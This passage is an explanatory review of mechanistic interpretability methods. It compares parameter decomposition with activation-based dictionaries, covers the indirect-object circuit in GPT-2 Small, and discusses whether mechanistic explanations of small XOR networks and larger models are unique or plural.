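The extra information doesn't necessarily recover the rotation. With one active piece per input, ASPD could give each of the 12 arrows its own latent and its own rank-one matrix, with no error in the activations or the output. Since the pieces don't have to add up to W, nothing would penalize this answer. Using activations can therefore remove an ambiguity in the weights but reintroduce feature splitting.

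Read and write directions also make it possible to connect pieces in different matrices. Cao and colleagues score the link from piece 1 to piece 2 as

link = average of (g₂ × g₁ × (v₁ · x)) × (u₁ · v₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are 1 when a piece is active and 0 otherwise. The first factor measures how strongly piece 1 acts on the inputs where both are active, and the second measures how well its output matches what piece 2 reads.

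Researchers tested ASPD on a well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 Small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work had traced this to attention heads that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. ASPD found weight pieces that match these roles, including one that detects duplicate names and passes its result to a later head that suppresses them. The second factor in the score is a kind of virtual weight, so interference remains a risk. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists the contamination of such weights as a reason to turn to parameter decomposition.

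### What each kind of unit is good for

The main argument for decomposing parameters is that they do the computing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter components as another set of coordinates for the same weights. The original architecture can run any combination of these components as its weights, whereas a researcher training a transcoder has to guess the form of the computation in advance. Parameter methods involve fewer such guesses, but restricting components to rank-one pieces of single matrices is still a guess about what a simple mechanism looks like.

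Editing a model and training it both change its parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest describing each training step as changes in the strength of existing subcomponents, plus whatever is new. They haven't tried this, but if it worked, it could show what a model learns from a given batch of data.

Activations have the different advantage of carrying content that people can put into words. A subcomponent is a pair of long lists of numbers, and people have to look at the texts on which it matters to interpret it.

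Content can also reveal structure that a list of separate parts would hide. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, in many cases, some of the units that influence a model's behaviour are products of a *filler* vector and a *role* vector. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" could be a filler and "subject of the sentence" its role. "Dog as subject" and "dog as object" would share a filler, while a dictionary might give them unrelated latents. The paper warns that an analysis will fail if it assumes the wrong basic units. This applies to both activations and parameters.

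### Influence is not computation

Even the right parameter components wouldn't be a complete explanation. The circuits that Bushnaq and colleagues traced in their language model are *attribution graphs*, which show influence but not the functions that produce it. A *computational graph* would include those functions, so someone could follow the computation from input to output.

One tiny network returns x₁ + x₂, and another returns x₁x₂. On the input (1, 1), increasing either number slightly has the same effect in both networks, so a graph based on gradients has the same two arrows with the same strengths. The graph therefore doesn't show whether a network adds or multiplies, even though the first network returns 2 and the second returns 1 on this input, and they return 1 and 0 on (1, 0).

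Bushnaq and colleagues say their explanations are incomplete because they leave out what happens at nonlinearities, where subcomponents combine in ways that adding them up doesn't capture. Their preliminary measurements suggest that subcomponents interact more simply at MLP neurons than they might have. They suspect that requiring unimportant subcomponents to be removable favours simpler interactions, since a subcomponent is hard to remove if many others depend on it. They don't regard the evidence as definitive.

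Activation methods have the same gap when they stop at attribution graphs.

### Whether the tests single out one explanation

In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to mechanistic explanations. They fix the behaviour to be explained and the criteria for a successful explanation, then ask whether only one explanation meets them.

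A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each was trained to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to enumerate every subnetwork, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own.

On average, each subnetwork also had about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as an OR gate if any value above 0 counts as "on", or as an AND gate if only 2 does.

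Starting from the algorithm didn't single out one mechanism. The researchers took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose states matched each algorithm's steps, then tested the matches by swapping in states from other inputs. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for both algorithms.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. Language models must fit many tasks into their weights, so counts from networks trained on a single easy task may exaggerate the problem.

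The test for subnetworks is also lenient, because it only runs each one alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard should justify leaving parts out. VPD's random and damaging masks are such a standard, and they rule out lookup tables. But the 159 matches had already passed intervention tests, and in the rotating layer several pairs of subcomponents are equally good under any masks.

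There is some evidence from larger models:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that had different structures but were interchangeable in function. It leaves open whether circuits built from learned features have the same problem.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that were enough to produce an answer in language models from three families, and tested every subset. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.
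- *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one.

The last result shows that behaviour alone can't reveal the mechanism, but it concerns different networks, so each could still have a unique explanation. The result also depends on a cutoff. A set of units counted if transplanting its activations from another input changed the answer accordingly more than 90% of the time. The paper finds that a network can cross such a cutoff during training, which changes its measured circuit size even though its accuracy stays the same.

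Non-uniqueness matters more in some cases than in others. The many pairs of rank-one pieces in the rotating layer are different ways of writing the same rotation, so reporting the rotation alone loses nothing. But an AND gate and an OR gate are different accounts of what a neuron contributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls sparse features underdetermined as mechanisms because they don't form a unique decomposition. This criticism is fair when someone presents one dictionary as the network's parts, but it would be less serious if the competing dictionaries described the same steps.

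### Several legitimate decompositions, or none

Williams and colleagues question whether a unique decomposition is a reasonable goal. They adopt a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains some phenomenon. These mechanisms can be nested. A biologist can treat a nerve cell's firing as a simple activity or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both levels are mechanistic.

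Williams and colleagues hold that several decompositions of one network can be legitimate, a position called *explanatory pluralism*. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose. They therefore object to Sharkey and colleagues' image of carving a network at its joints. Feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes that there is one correct level of detail.

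Under pluralism, some decompositions are still better than others for a given purpose. The single component is better than the 12 latents for changing the rotating layer's angle, by the standards Williams and colleagues propose, but one of the latents is more convenient for detecting when the arrow points to three o'clock. Pluralism also doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who found conflicting explanations even when they held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed. They suggest that some of the conflict may be unavoidable, as in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics are based on different underlying quantities but give identical predictions.

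A more radical possibility is that large networks have no true set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all their criteria strong candidates for a network's real mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Their method assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If it did, they say, nobody could separate it into functional units.

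A network's natural divisions might also be a matter of degree, like the residual stream's partially canonical axes. Bushnaq and colleagues note that some subcomponents affect an output more than others, although their present method mostly sorts them into important and unimportant. They propose using a sliding scale instead. One decomposition could then explain a prediction roughly with a few parts or more accurately with more parts, depending on how much accuracy someone needs.
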